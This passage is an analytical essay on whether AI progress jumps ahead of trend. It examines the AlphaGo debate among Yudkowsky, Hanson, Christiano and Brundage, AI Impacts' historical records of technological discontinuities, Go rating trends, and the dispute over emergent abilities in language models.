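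In the same piece he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He took this to mean that reality was further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He could be right, because evidence can favour a theory that didn't predict it if the rival theory made it even less likely. But an event that surprises both sides of an argument may also have a cause that neither proposed.

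### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, proposed such a cause in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the Seoul match began. He thought the win over Fan Hui was impressive, but argued that before calling it a leap, one should subtract the gains DeepMind got from using more hardware, data and people than anyone before.

He began by correcting the baseline. DeepMind's chart compared AlphaGo with programs such as Crazy Stone but left out two newer ones that used neural networks. Zen19X had briefly reached 7 dan, a high amateur grade, on KGS, the internet server where DeepMind got its human games. One or two people at Facebook had built the other, darkfmcts3, which held a solid 5 dan, two or three grades above its level a few months earlier. So progress in computer Go was already speeding up when AlphaGo appeared, though including these two programs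 closes only part of the gap to it.

The hardware adjustment is the largest. The biggest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used none. No earlier Go program had reported using as much computing power as AlphaGo. With a single GPU, Brundage says, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. He suggests keeping separate records for programs that use small and large amounts of computing power, as one would for boats with and without engines.

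"Slightly" understates the single-GPU version's lead of 252 Elo points, which is enough to score about 81%. Brundage's own figures for Facebook's program also weaken the case for a hardware explanation. The largest version of that program used 64 GPUs, whereas AlphaGo was about level with Fan Hui, a professional, using eight. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's program had fewer CPUs, but hardware cannot account for all of AlphaGo's lead over it.

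The hardware adjustment also supports Yudkowsky in one respect. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and Brundage concluded that humans may occupy a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. If DeepMind had done the same project ten or twenty years later, he wrote, hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman in one leap. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that insights have bigger effects when they arrive late, after the hardware has built up. Brundage and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much credit the insight deserves.

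Brundage could only ask how much AlphaGo depended on data from human games, because nobody outside DeepMind knew. AlphaGo Zero later did without human games, but it needed millions of games of self-play, which take a lot of computing, so adjusting for data meant making another adjustment for hardware.

Brundage also considered the effort behind AlphaGo. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, and some of them, such as David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew a great deal about Go programs. He thought that a large team of experts should be expected to make progress. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied the program that learned Atari video games to Go and got the same result.

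Adjusting for effort is difficult because nobody knows how many points a tenth researcher adds, though a chart shows how many a second GPU adds. Brundage accepts this, saying that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo departed from a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone models such trends.

Even if a perfect adjustment explained the leap, it would still have been a leap to the people watching at the time. Someone following the ratings of Go programs in 2015 could have foreseen AlphaGo only if they also knew that Google was about to spend heavily on the problem. Some experts had partly anticipated this. Brundage reports that at a gathering on AI for games about a year earlier, attendees generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress at Go with a concerted effort.

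### Little money and large jumps

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, generalized the point about effort. In a long online discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he argued that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He said that to predict AlphaGo Zero, one would mainly need to know how playing strength depends on research spending, and then work out what happens when a large team replaces a single programmer.

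A hypothetical example shows why this would let a newcomer cause a leap in a small field but not in a large one. Suppose progress in both fields follows the same smooth law, in which each doubling of the total work ever done on a problem adds 100 rating points. If people have done 20 person-years of work, a team of 20 can double the total in one year and gain 100 points. If they have done 2,000 person-years, the same team adds 1% to the total in a year and gains between one and two points.

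Christiano expects companies to spend enormous sums on AI long before it transforms the world, so by then AI should resemble the second field. Yudkowsky had no strong view on how strength at Go depended on spending, and it was not obvious to him that knowing this would settle their disagreement.

The explanation has two weaknesses. First, Christiano admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games, and he called his account closer to a prediction than to an explanation of known facts. Second, the explanation depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people worked on Go, more worked on programs that play games, and far more worked on neural networks. If a small group transforms a crowded field with a new technique, someone can always say afterwards that the technique was its own field, with hardly anyone working on it. The rule therefore makes a prediction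 only if one names the field in advance.

A week later Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tried to work out how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo had been. Christiano first counted in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By his count, the version that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, with one stone due to extra computing, so it was hardly ahead of the trend. The strongest later version was another 8 stones better, and he put it five or six years ahead.

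Yudkowsky distrusted this measure. He said Elo was the obvious scale for Go, and that anyone who looks for another in hindsight may find one on which the jump disappears. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo points and got a larger answer. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, a program 3,200 points above the best of 2012 represented 16 years of progress. It had taken five years, so it was 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for the inflated ratings that self-play produces, and settled on about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

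By the same calculation, the version that beat Fan Hui was about 1,200 points above the 2012 program and came roughly three years early. The size of the leap therefore depends heavily on whether one means the 2015 or the 2017 version of AlphaGo. Christiano was right that the famous victories came only modestly ahead of schedule, but the series as a whole was far ahead, as Yudkowsky said.

### Small novelty, large effect

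Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano was that gradual progress in technology need not produce gradual progress in results. He said that if one counts everything AlphaGo was built from, including standard neural-network training methods and Google's chips, only a little of it was new, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He also argued that nobody launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design without having a tenth of our effect on the world.

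The experiments in which DeepMind removed parts of AlphaGo support half of this. Adding a policy network was a modest step for anyone who knew the research, yet it raised the rollouts-only program's rating by almost 1,000 points. But unlike his examples of Bitcoin and the chimpanzee, AlphaGo had no final ingredient without which the rest was nearly useless. Any two of its three main parts were enough to outplay Crazy Stone, so someone who had most of AlphaGo's ideas would have had a good deal of its strength.

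His 2021 reply that AlphaGo contained very little innovation also seems to conflict with his 2016 claim that DeepMind had a big insight. He can hold both views if "big" describes the insight's effect. But then saying that a big insight caused the jump only tells us that whatever caused the jump had a large effect.

In the conversation with his colleagues, Christiano answered that new inventions do sometimes arrive suddenly, but they start out too weak to matter much. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it was important, and as it improved, aviation became an industry with many firms and steady progress. He regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme exception, but even that project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in the country that spent the most on weapons. Yudkowsky thought that with enough ingenuity one could draw a graph that made even the bomb look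 like ordinary progress, for example by plotting destruction against the spending of the whole arms industry.

Yudkowsky and Christiano compared AI with different things, and AlphaGo doesn't show which comparison is better. It was a sudden invention, as Yudkowsky says, but it came in a game where success had little effect on the economy, which is where Christiano would expect one.

### How much one event can show

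Hanson's reply does not depend on how AlphaGo came about. In 2016 he granted that a small team working in secret can make a lumpy gain in a single product. But he argues that an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would have abilities as broad as a nation's, and that nations grow much more steadily than firms because a nation's growth combines the work of many teams. For example, if an AI's overall ability is the average of a hundred equal skills and one of them doubles overnight, the average rises by 1%.

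The weak point of this argument is its assumption that skills improve separately. When one method improves many skills at once, averaging over skills no longer smooths the result. DeepMind's Atari program had already learned dozens of games with one design. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later commented under Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that much of the post would also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. OpenAI had taken a simple, standard type of network, given it a great deal of computing power, and beaten many specialised programs without training it for their tasks.

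Hanson also argued that one case should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common large gains are. We learn little from a single large earthquake about how common earthquakes of each size are, because we already knew that large ones happen now and then. He said that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether he is right depends on why one was looking at Go. Suppose AI researchers work on 100 tasks. If progress is smooth, each task has a 2% chance of a huge jump in a given decade, and if it is lumpy, each has a 10% chance. A huge jump somewhere is then 87% likely in the smooth world and almost certain in the lumpy one, so learning that one occurred is only weak evidence that progress is lumpy. But a jump at Go in particular is five times as likely in the lumpy world, so it is stronger evidence for someone who had picked Go beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016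 that, in earlier private conversations, he had named a sharp gain at Go by a neural network as a warning sign. If so, AlphaGo was stronger evidence for him than for people who noticed it because it was in the news, though others cannot check those conversations.

In a podcast, Yudkowsky complained that he could not see what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson responded in 2018 by proposing a test. More important papers get more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be spread more unequally than those in other fields. Because some fields cite more than others, the test divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 300 citations where the average is 30 then counts the same as one with 50 where the average is 5. Hanson cited a paper in *Science* reporting that, after this correction,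 citations in most fields follow the same distribution. He predicted that recent machine learning would follow it too.

Nobody appears to have published the citation result for machine learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson said that the lumpiness of citations does not vary by field, but he was repeating the general finding and gave no separate figures for AI.

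The test probably wouldn't settle much. Hanson acknowledged that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the year's largest advance would get the same share of citations whether it was huge or small, and every field would produce the same curve. Issawiki, a personal wiki with notes on AI, points out that citations are very unequal in every field, so one team might be able to pull ahead even if AI is no lumpier than other fields. Common measures of inequality also fall as the number of papers grows, which would make a booming field look more equal than it is. And if Yudkowsky is right that a small novelty can break a trend, measuring the influence of ideas is a poor way to find jumps in performance.

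Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, out of line with a world in which all teams progress smoothly and equally, but he did not think it was out of line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. One can check this historical claim by counting past jumps, which is easier than interpreting citations.

### Inside the laboratory and outside

All of these arguments rely on what DeepMind chose to publish. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether playing strength also jumped inside DeepMind, and how good the second-best design was. If the team tried and discarded many designs, each a little better than the last, its own progress might have been quite smooth. Outsiders would see only the final design and compare it with another team's program.

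The published evidence suggests, on balance, that progress inside DeepMind was gradual. Its repeated rounds of retraining before the Seoul match must have produced programs of intermediate strength, though their ratings are not public. AlphaGo Zero's rating also rose smoothly during training, but this only shows how one finished design improved as it learned, not how good the previous design was or how many designs failed before it.

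Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty over Codex, a code-writing program that OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky said that it had "suddenly popped into existence one day" at a surprisingly high level. He was comparing it with earlier public coding assistants, and said explicitly that he did not mean earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano, who was thinking of the prototypes, said that such models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size, and that the public sees a jump because a company has to release some version first.

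Progress can also look smooth only in hindsight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports a small improvement on some test in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone later works out the right scale and finds that the growth rate was constant.

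The difference between the two views matters to people deciding how to prepare. If progress inside a laboratory is gradual, its staff can see what is coming and warn others, provided they measure that progress and are willing to speak up. The difference matters much less to the original question of whether one team can get far ahead of the rest, because a company that improves steadily in private can end up with just as large a lead as one that has a sudden insight.

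How long a lead lasts matters too. Nobody else could quickly build an AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky took in 2017 as a sign that DeepMind had either chips or expertise that others lacked. But DeepMind published its method, and by 2022 anyone could download KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A single team did get far ahead at Go, but its lead lasted a few years at most.

### What would change their minds

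Brundage took the clearest position, and he did so before the match. He wrote that people should raise their estimate of how far these methods could scale and generalize if self-play alone proved sufficient, or if the same kinds of network became superhuman at other games. AlphaGo Zero met the first condition in 2017.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if he saw single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates would especially influence him. AlphaGo Zero seems to be an example of what he asked for, since DeepMind's improved network designs together added over 1,000 Elo points. He would presumably answer that Go is too narrow to count.

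Christiano's view rules out more outcomes. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it doubles in a single year. He told Yudkowsky that his own prediction would be wrong if AI led to something like the engineering of whole solar systems by 2025. A giant leap in a field where many well-funded teams had been making steady progress would also count against his view. Still, Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

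It is harder to say what would change Yudkowsky's mind. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a success for his view while making no predictions about the next few years that differed from anyone else's. Yudkowsky answered that he is more confident about what happens after AI has become very powerful than about the period before. He did say that if humans had become more intelligent than other apes simply by growing more of the same brain, with predictable returns, then intelligence would be less dangerous than he believes. Christiano thinks human intelligence mostly did develop this way.

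By 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought that language models supported his own side. In their conversation, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3's breadth refuted Hanson's expectation that abilities would come one field at a time, though he called its generality "weirdly shallow". Christiano pointed out that GPT-3 had cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-2. He saw deep learning as a typical growing industry, with fewer surprises each year.

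GPT-3 fits neither of the 2008 positions well. It acquired many skills at once from one simple design, which Hanson had not expected. But OpenAI built it mainly by enlarging a known type of network, which rivals with enough money could also do, whereas Yudkowsky had described one team pulling ahead through insight.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to testing their disagreement when they discussed coding. Christiano thought Codex was still not useful in 2021, and expected poor coding assistants to be followed by slightly less poor ones until they greatly sped up programmers' work. Yudkowsky expected Codex's ability to rise in several jumps over the years, with imitators following. Christiano offered to bet, but they did not agree on how large a rise would count as a jump.

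## Historical records: how often progress jumps ahead of its trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the main count of past jumps in technology. Its researchers looked for times when a technology suddenly got far ahead of its past trend, in areas ranging from pyramids to superconductors. Their count bears on Hanson's claim that AlphaGo was no larger a lump of progress than earlier ones in computing.

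### Counting in years

The researchers choose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect past records on it. For each new record they estimate how fast the measure had been rising, then calculate

discontinuity = (new record − previous record) / past rate − years since the previous record

In their example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new invention reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention came 95 years early. If progress was exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

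Most of the judgement lies in estimating the past rate of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. After one jump they kept using the old rate, and after two in a row they accepted that a faster trend had begun. A record that stands still for a century and then returns to its trend in one step does not count, because the formula subtracts the time since the previous record. Finally, a researcher decided whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, which made it "robust", or whether the earlier data were so patchy that nobody should have been surprised.

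### Ten large jumps and 53 others

Across 38 trends, the researchers found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of these were robust and worth more than a century of progress. In an average trend, the large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the data points and 14% of the total progress. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, even though the researchers had picked these trends because they looked jumpy.

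The ten large jumps had widely varying causes. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic put the record for crossing speed about 350 years ahead of its trend. Ships had held the record until then, and they had got faster only slowly. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903 but could not fly far enough to compete. Once their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles that the crossing required, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record together. Someone could have foreseen the jump by also following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following ships alone.

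Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Makers of explosives had raised this figure about fourfold over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs raised it more than two thousandfold. The jump came from a new source of energy, because the bombs used atomic nuclei and all earlier explosives had used chemical reactions. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power.

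The third example is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was built mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. It never filled its holds, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. The researchers had no full record of ship sizes, so they compared it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. On an exponential trend fitted to those ships' sizes, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But a hyperbola, which steepens faster than any exponential, fits the sizes better, and on that trend the *Great Eastern* came 11 to 13 years early.

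A jump is often the start of a faster trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new material in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of that trend, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. AlphaGo fits this pattern. By Christiano's estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo, after beating Fan Hui, gained 119 a month. Anyone who knew the pattern in October 2015 had reason to expect faster progress than the old rate over the next five months, but the pattern gave no basis for predicting how much faster.

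Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that came closer to tracking what the product was for, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. The sixteen trends of the first kind contained 73 jumps of ten years or more, while the six of the second kind contained two, neither of them large. This makes sense, because a designer can push one feature a long way by giving up others, as Brunel did. A Go program's purpose is to win, so its Elo rating belongs with the second group, where a large jump would be more unusual. However, six trends are very few, and the trends for ships and buildings often count the same ship or building more than once.

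### Chess, image recognition and the missing case

Two of the 21 case studies come from AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure was in 2008 and was worth four years. (AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier page, dates the jump to 2007 and makes it slightly over five years.)

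Even that jump came partly from a change in the testing hardware. The association moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory, just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Rybka also made a large jump on other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, so the new software contributed as well.

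Testing on standard hardware helps explain why the chess record is so smooth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips and never appeared on the Swedish list. The list therefore leaves out gains from a sudden increase in hardware, and Brundage thought such an increase explained much of AlphaGo's lead.

The other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 entered ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of them, and no team in the previous two years had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this less than ten years ahead of trend. But the contest had run twice before, so the trend is based on only two points, and it would be hard to call almost any third result surprising.

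The completed case studies do not include Go. AI Impacts mentions a claim that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several games with one method, was a discontinuity, but its researchers have not investigated it. They also did not study speech recognition, where *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes a jump in 2011. Accuracy on ordinary conversation had been levelling off until deep neural networks arrived. The study examined two AI trends and left out at least two promising candidates, so it can't confirm or refute what Hanson said about computing.

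### Applying the method to Go

Anyone can try the calculation for Go, because the website computer-go.info lists public games between people and leading programs from 1986 onwards. The program began with a handicap of extra stones in most of the early games.

*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, gives rules for putting these games on one scale. Amateur grades rise from 30 kyu, a beginner, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up, and each grade is worth one stone. Professional grades are a third of a stone apart, and the top one, professional 9 dan, equals amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ stones.

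In November 1997 a program called HandTalk, given an 11-stone handicap, beat two of three trainee professionals who were about amateur 6 dan. That puts it 10.5 stones below 6 dan, or between 5 and 6 kyu. In March 2012 another program, Zen, given four stones, beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, which puts Zen at 5.5 dan. Programs had gained ten stones in just over 14 years.

Then progress against top professionals stalled. Programs given four stones beat 9-dan professionals again in 2013, 2014 and March 2015, but Crazy Stone lost to Chikun Cho that month with three stones. A year later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, also 9 dan, with no handicap, which is 3.5 stones better than Zen's result. The table counts AlphaGo's two matches as one advance and shows how far that advance was ahead of trends based on different sets of earlier games.

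| Start of trend | Last point before AlphaGo | Stones gained per year | Years of progress in 3.5 stones | Years that passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | March 2015 | 0.58 | 6.1 | 1 | 5 years early |
| November 1997 | March 2012 | 0.70 | 5.0 | 4 | 1 year early |
| August 2008 | March 2012 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.6 years late |

The last row begins when MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer and given a nine-stone handicap, beat an 8-dan professional. As the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* explains, Monte Carlo tree search had brought a rapid advance and let programs benefit from faster computers again. Someone who extended the line from those years would have expected a program to equal the top professionals in 2014, but would have seen no progress to extend if they had looked only at the years from 2012 to 2015.

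All three answers are under ten years, but they assume that AlphaGo was exactly 9 dan. It might have beaten Lee even after giving him a handicap, and each stone of handicap would add between eight and 21 months. Later versions were far stronger, and Christiano's estimate of about ten years was for the 2017 program.

The early results are also uncertain. In 1998 a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games learning HandTalk's weaknesses beat it after giving it at least 17 stones. By the same rules, that makes the program about 21 kyu, some 16 stones weaker than it had looked against the trainees a year earlier. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but computer-go.info attributes the gap more to his practice. If the old programs were weaker than their results suggest, progress before 2012 was faster than the record shows, and AlphaGo was less far ahead of the trend.

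### Slow across the human range, fast past the professionals

Researchers at AI Impacts also tested Yudkowsky's claim, made about AlphaGo, that programs cross the range of human skill quickly. They looked up when programs first played as well as a human beginner and when they first matched the best human players.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
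| Go | beginner, before 1987 | best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The draughts figure comes from AI Impacts (2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) ends the period in 2006 because winning one match in 1997 did not prove that Deep Blue was the better player overall. Ending it in 1997 would still give 40 years. The starting dates are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, when programs rarely played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the first competent programs for this real-time war video game from private conversations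 with people who write such programs.

Labelling photographs is the exception, and its human range may be unusually narrow. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained group was five people, who typically got 81% right, and the trained standard was one person, who got 94.9% right. The untrained people had been recognising objects all their lives and only lacked practice with the contest's categories, a head start that beginners at chess don't have.

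The figures for Go are compatible with how quickly AlphaGo passed the professionals. A 30-kyu beginner is 38 stones below the top professionals, while the whole professional range, from 1 dan to 9 dan, covers less than three. At 0.7 stones a year, a program would take about 54 years to go from beginner to top professional, but only about four to cross the professional range. Steady progress would therefore look slow to most Go players and alarmingly fast to a professional.

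In March 2015 the best public programs were near the bottom of the professional range. A year later AlphaGo was at or above the top, so programs crossed that range in about one year, instead of the four years implied by the old rate. But computer-go.info assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level. Among strong players a stone probably decides more games, so the professional range would look wider on the Elo scale.

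Go programs played at a strong amateur level from 2011 to 2015, a period that popular accounts tend to skip. Zen reached 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011, a rank most hobbyists never reach. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat leading programs in matches without a handicap, defeating Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. The best programs were already close to professional strength before DeepMind published any work on Go.

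In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander recalls finding the narrow-range argument really convincing. He changed his mind when he saw the longer record, in which chess programs took fifty years to get from the worst human players to the best. He still calls AlphaGo a "pretty big leap" after a long period of gradual improvement. The stone scale also shows gradual improvement, but the leap looks smaller on it than he suggests.

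### What the records cannot show

The researchers were looking for jumps, so their trends contain more of them than a random sample would. For this reason, they describe their frequencies as a loose upper bound. They collected about ninety suggestions, and Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. When they wrote up their method, they had not yet examined around fifty of the suggestions.

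The researchers also usually chose the measure after someone had suggested the invention. For a cotton gin, they could have measured output per worker, cost, injuries or the value of the crop. They took whichever measures had data and seemed likely to jump. This leaves room for hindsight, which Yudkowsky complained about when Christiano measured AlphaGo in stones.

Brundage's difficulty with AlphaGo applies to the whole study, because a record of results combines the effects of better methods and bigger budgets. The project that built the first atomic bombs, for example, presumably cost far more than any earlier explosives research. In Go, programmers began trying deep neural networks in late 2014, at about the same time as large companies began funding Go research. The programs in the record ran on hardware ranging from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's network of machines.

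Issawiki quotes a proposed test for separating the contribution of hardware from that of newer knowledge about neural networks. Someone who knows only what researchers understood about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s would try to match modern results using modern hardware. If that person built a strong Go program, most of the progress would be due to hardware.

### The case for expecting no jump in advanced AI

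Researchers at AI Impacts found no convincing argument that advanced AI is more likely than other technologies to arrive with a large jump, though they consider the question open. They start from the rarity of large jumps in general and then assess each argument that AI is different.

One argument is that steady technical progress could produce a sudden jump in value on reaching some threshold. One reply uses the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed might jump, but the gun would cost so much more that buyers would gain little from switching. Nuclear weapons fit this account, because their power per weight jumped but their power per dollar did not clearly do so. The reply works only if people can foresee the threshold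 and have the money to aim for it, and nobody spent heavily on Go until Google did.

Another argument is that intelligence might rest on one simple idea, so finding it would bring an enormous gain. The reply is that people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare. Several of the other replies also rely on this rarity. But when the researchers called the base rate "extremely low", they had verified only about five jumps of ten years or more, whereas their finished count has 63 events. The true rate must be lower than the rate in their hand-picked trends, but the later count still weakens the replies that depend on jumps being rare.

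A further objection is that a jump in any one of many important abilities could matter. On average, each trend in the study had one large robust jump per thousand years. Suppose a hundred AI abilities matter, and each behaves like one of those trends, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them jumps a century ahead within ten years is then about 63%. If the true rate is only a tenth as high, because the researchers chose trends prone to jumps, the chance is still about 10%.

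## Controlled experiments: abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Language models allow a cleaner test than historical records do, because a laboratory can train several models that differ mainly in size and give them all the same tasks. Size here means both the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. The two usually grow together.

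### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called such abilities emergent, using the definition that Krakauer and colleagues later criticised.

One of the tests covered arithmetic, with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Each prompt gave the model two solved problems and a new one to solve. GPT-3's score stayed near zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a family of Google models, also rose sharply, at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

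Another curve shows scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model did poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested trying a network that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right, with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and it did better than guessing. A forecast that extended GPT-3's flat curve or relied on its developers' explanation would have been wrong.

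Wei and colleagues concluded that a chance-level score does not show how far away an ability is. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, still included dozens on which the largest models scored no better than chance, and the next model might pass any of them. The researchers warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. There is also no fixed model size at which an ability appears. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not, possibly because Google had trained it on better data.

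These curves come from models built between 2020 and 2022, and today's leading models add three-digit numbers easily. But researchers still disagree about why the curves bend so sharply.

### Twenty steps in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had improved steadily and that the scoring made the improvement look sudden.

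A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one, so a model that was certain and right has a loss of zero. Suppose that average loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability p of getting one token right, exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. But if an answer needs n correct tokens and partly correct answers get no credit, the expected score is roughly pⁿ. The table shows the result for a task with 20 steps.

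| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about one in a million |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80%, the largest improvement in the table, makes almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. A model that usually fails becomes one that usually succeeds when the rate rises from 90% to 99%.

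The last column still rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues give two further reasons why published graphs look so abrupt. First, the tests were short. A model with 80% accuracy per step has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 such tasks, and will then seem to lack the ability altogether. Second, researchers had few large models to plot. OpenAI offered outsiders four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

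They tested the argument on GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted how many digits of each answer were wrong, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two of its 39 scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That figure proves little by itself, because the two methods may simply be popular. Rescoring the same answers provides better evidence. When they replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice score with the Brier score, the jumps they had picked out disappeared.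 For a question with two options, the Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the correct one. If p rises from 0.30 to 0.49, the multiple-choice score stays at zero while the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.26.

The researchers also created apparent jumps in ability on purpose. They trained image networks of increasing size to compress and redraw photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs that a network redrew to within a fixed error, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

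### When only a perfect answer counts

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, stating that some of the claimed abilities are mirages, that language models may have real emergent abilities, and that the best metric depends on what people want.

People often want a perfect answer. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless to the caller, even though the other nine are right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that we need to ask what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as whether the metric is continuous. So although the arithmetic of 20 steps removes the leap, there is still a threshold at which whole answers become usable.

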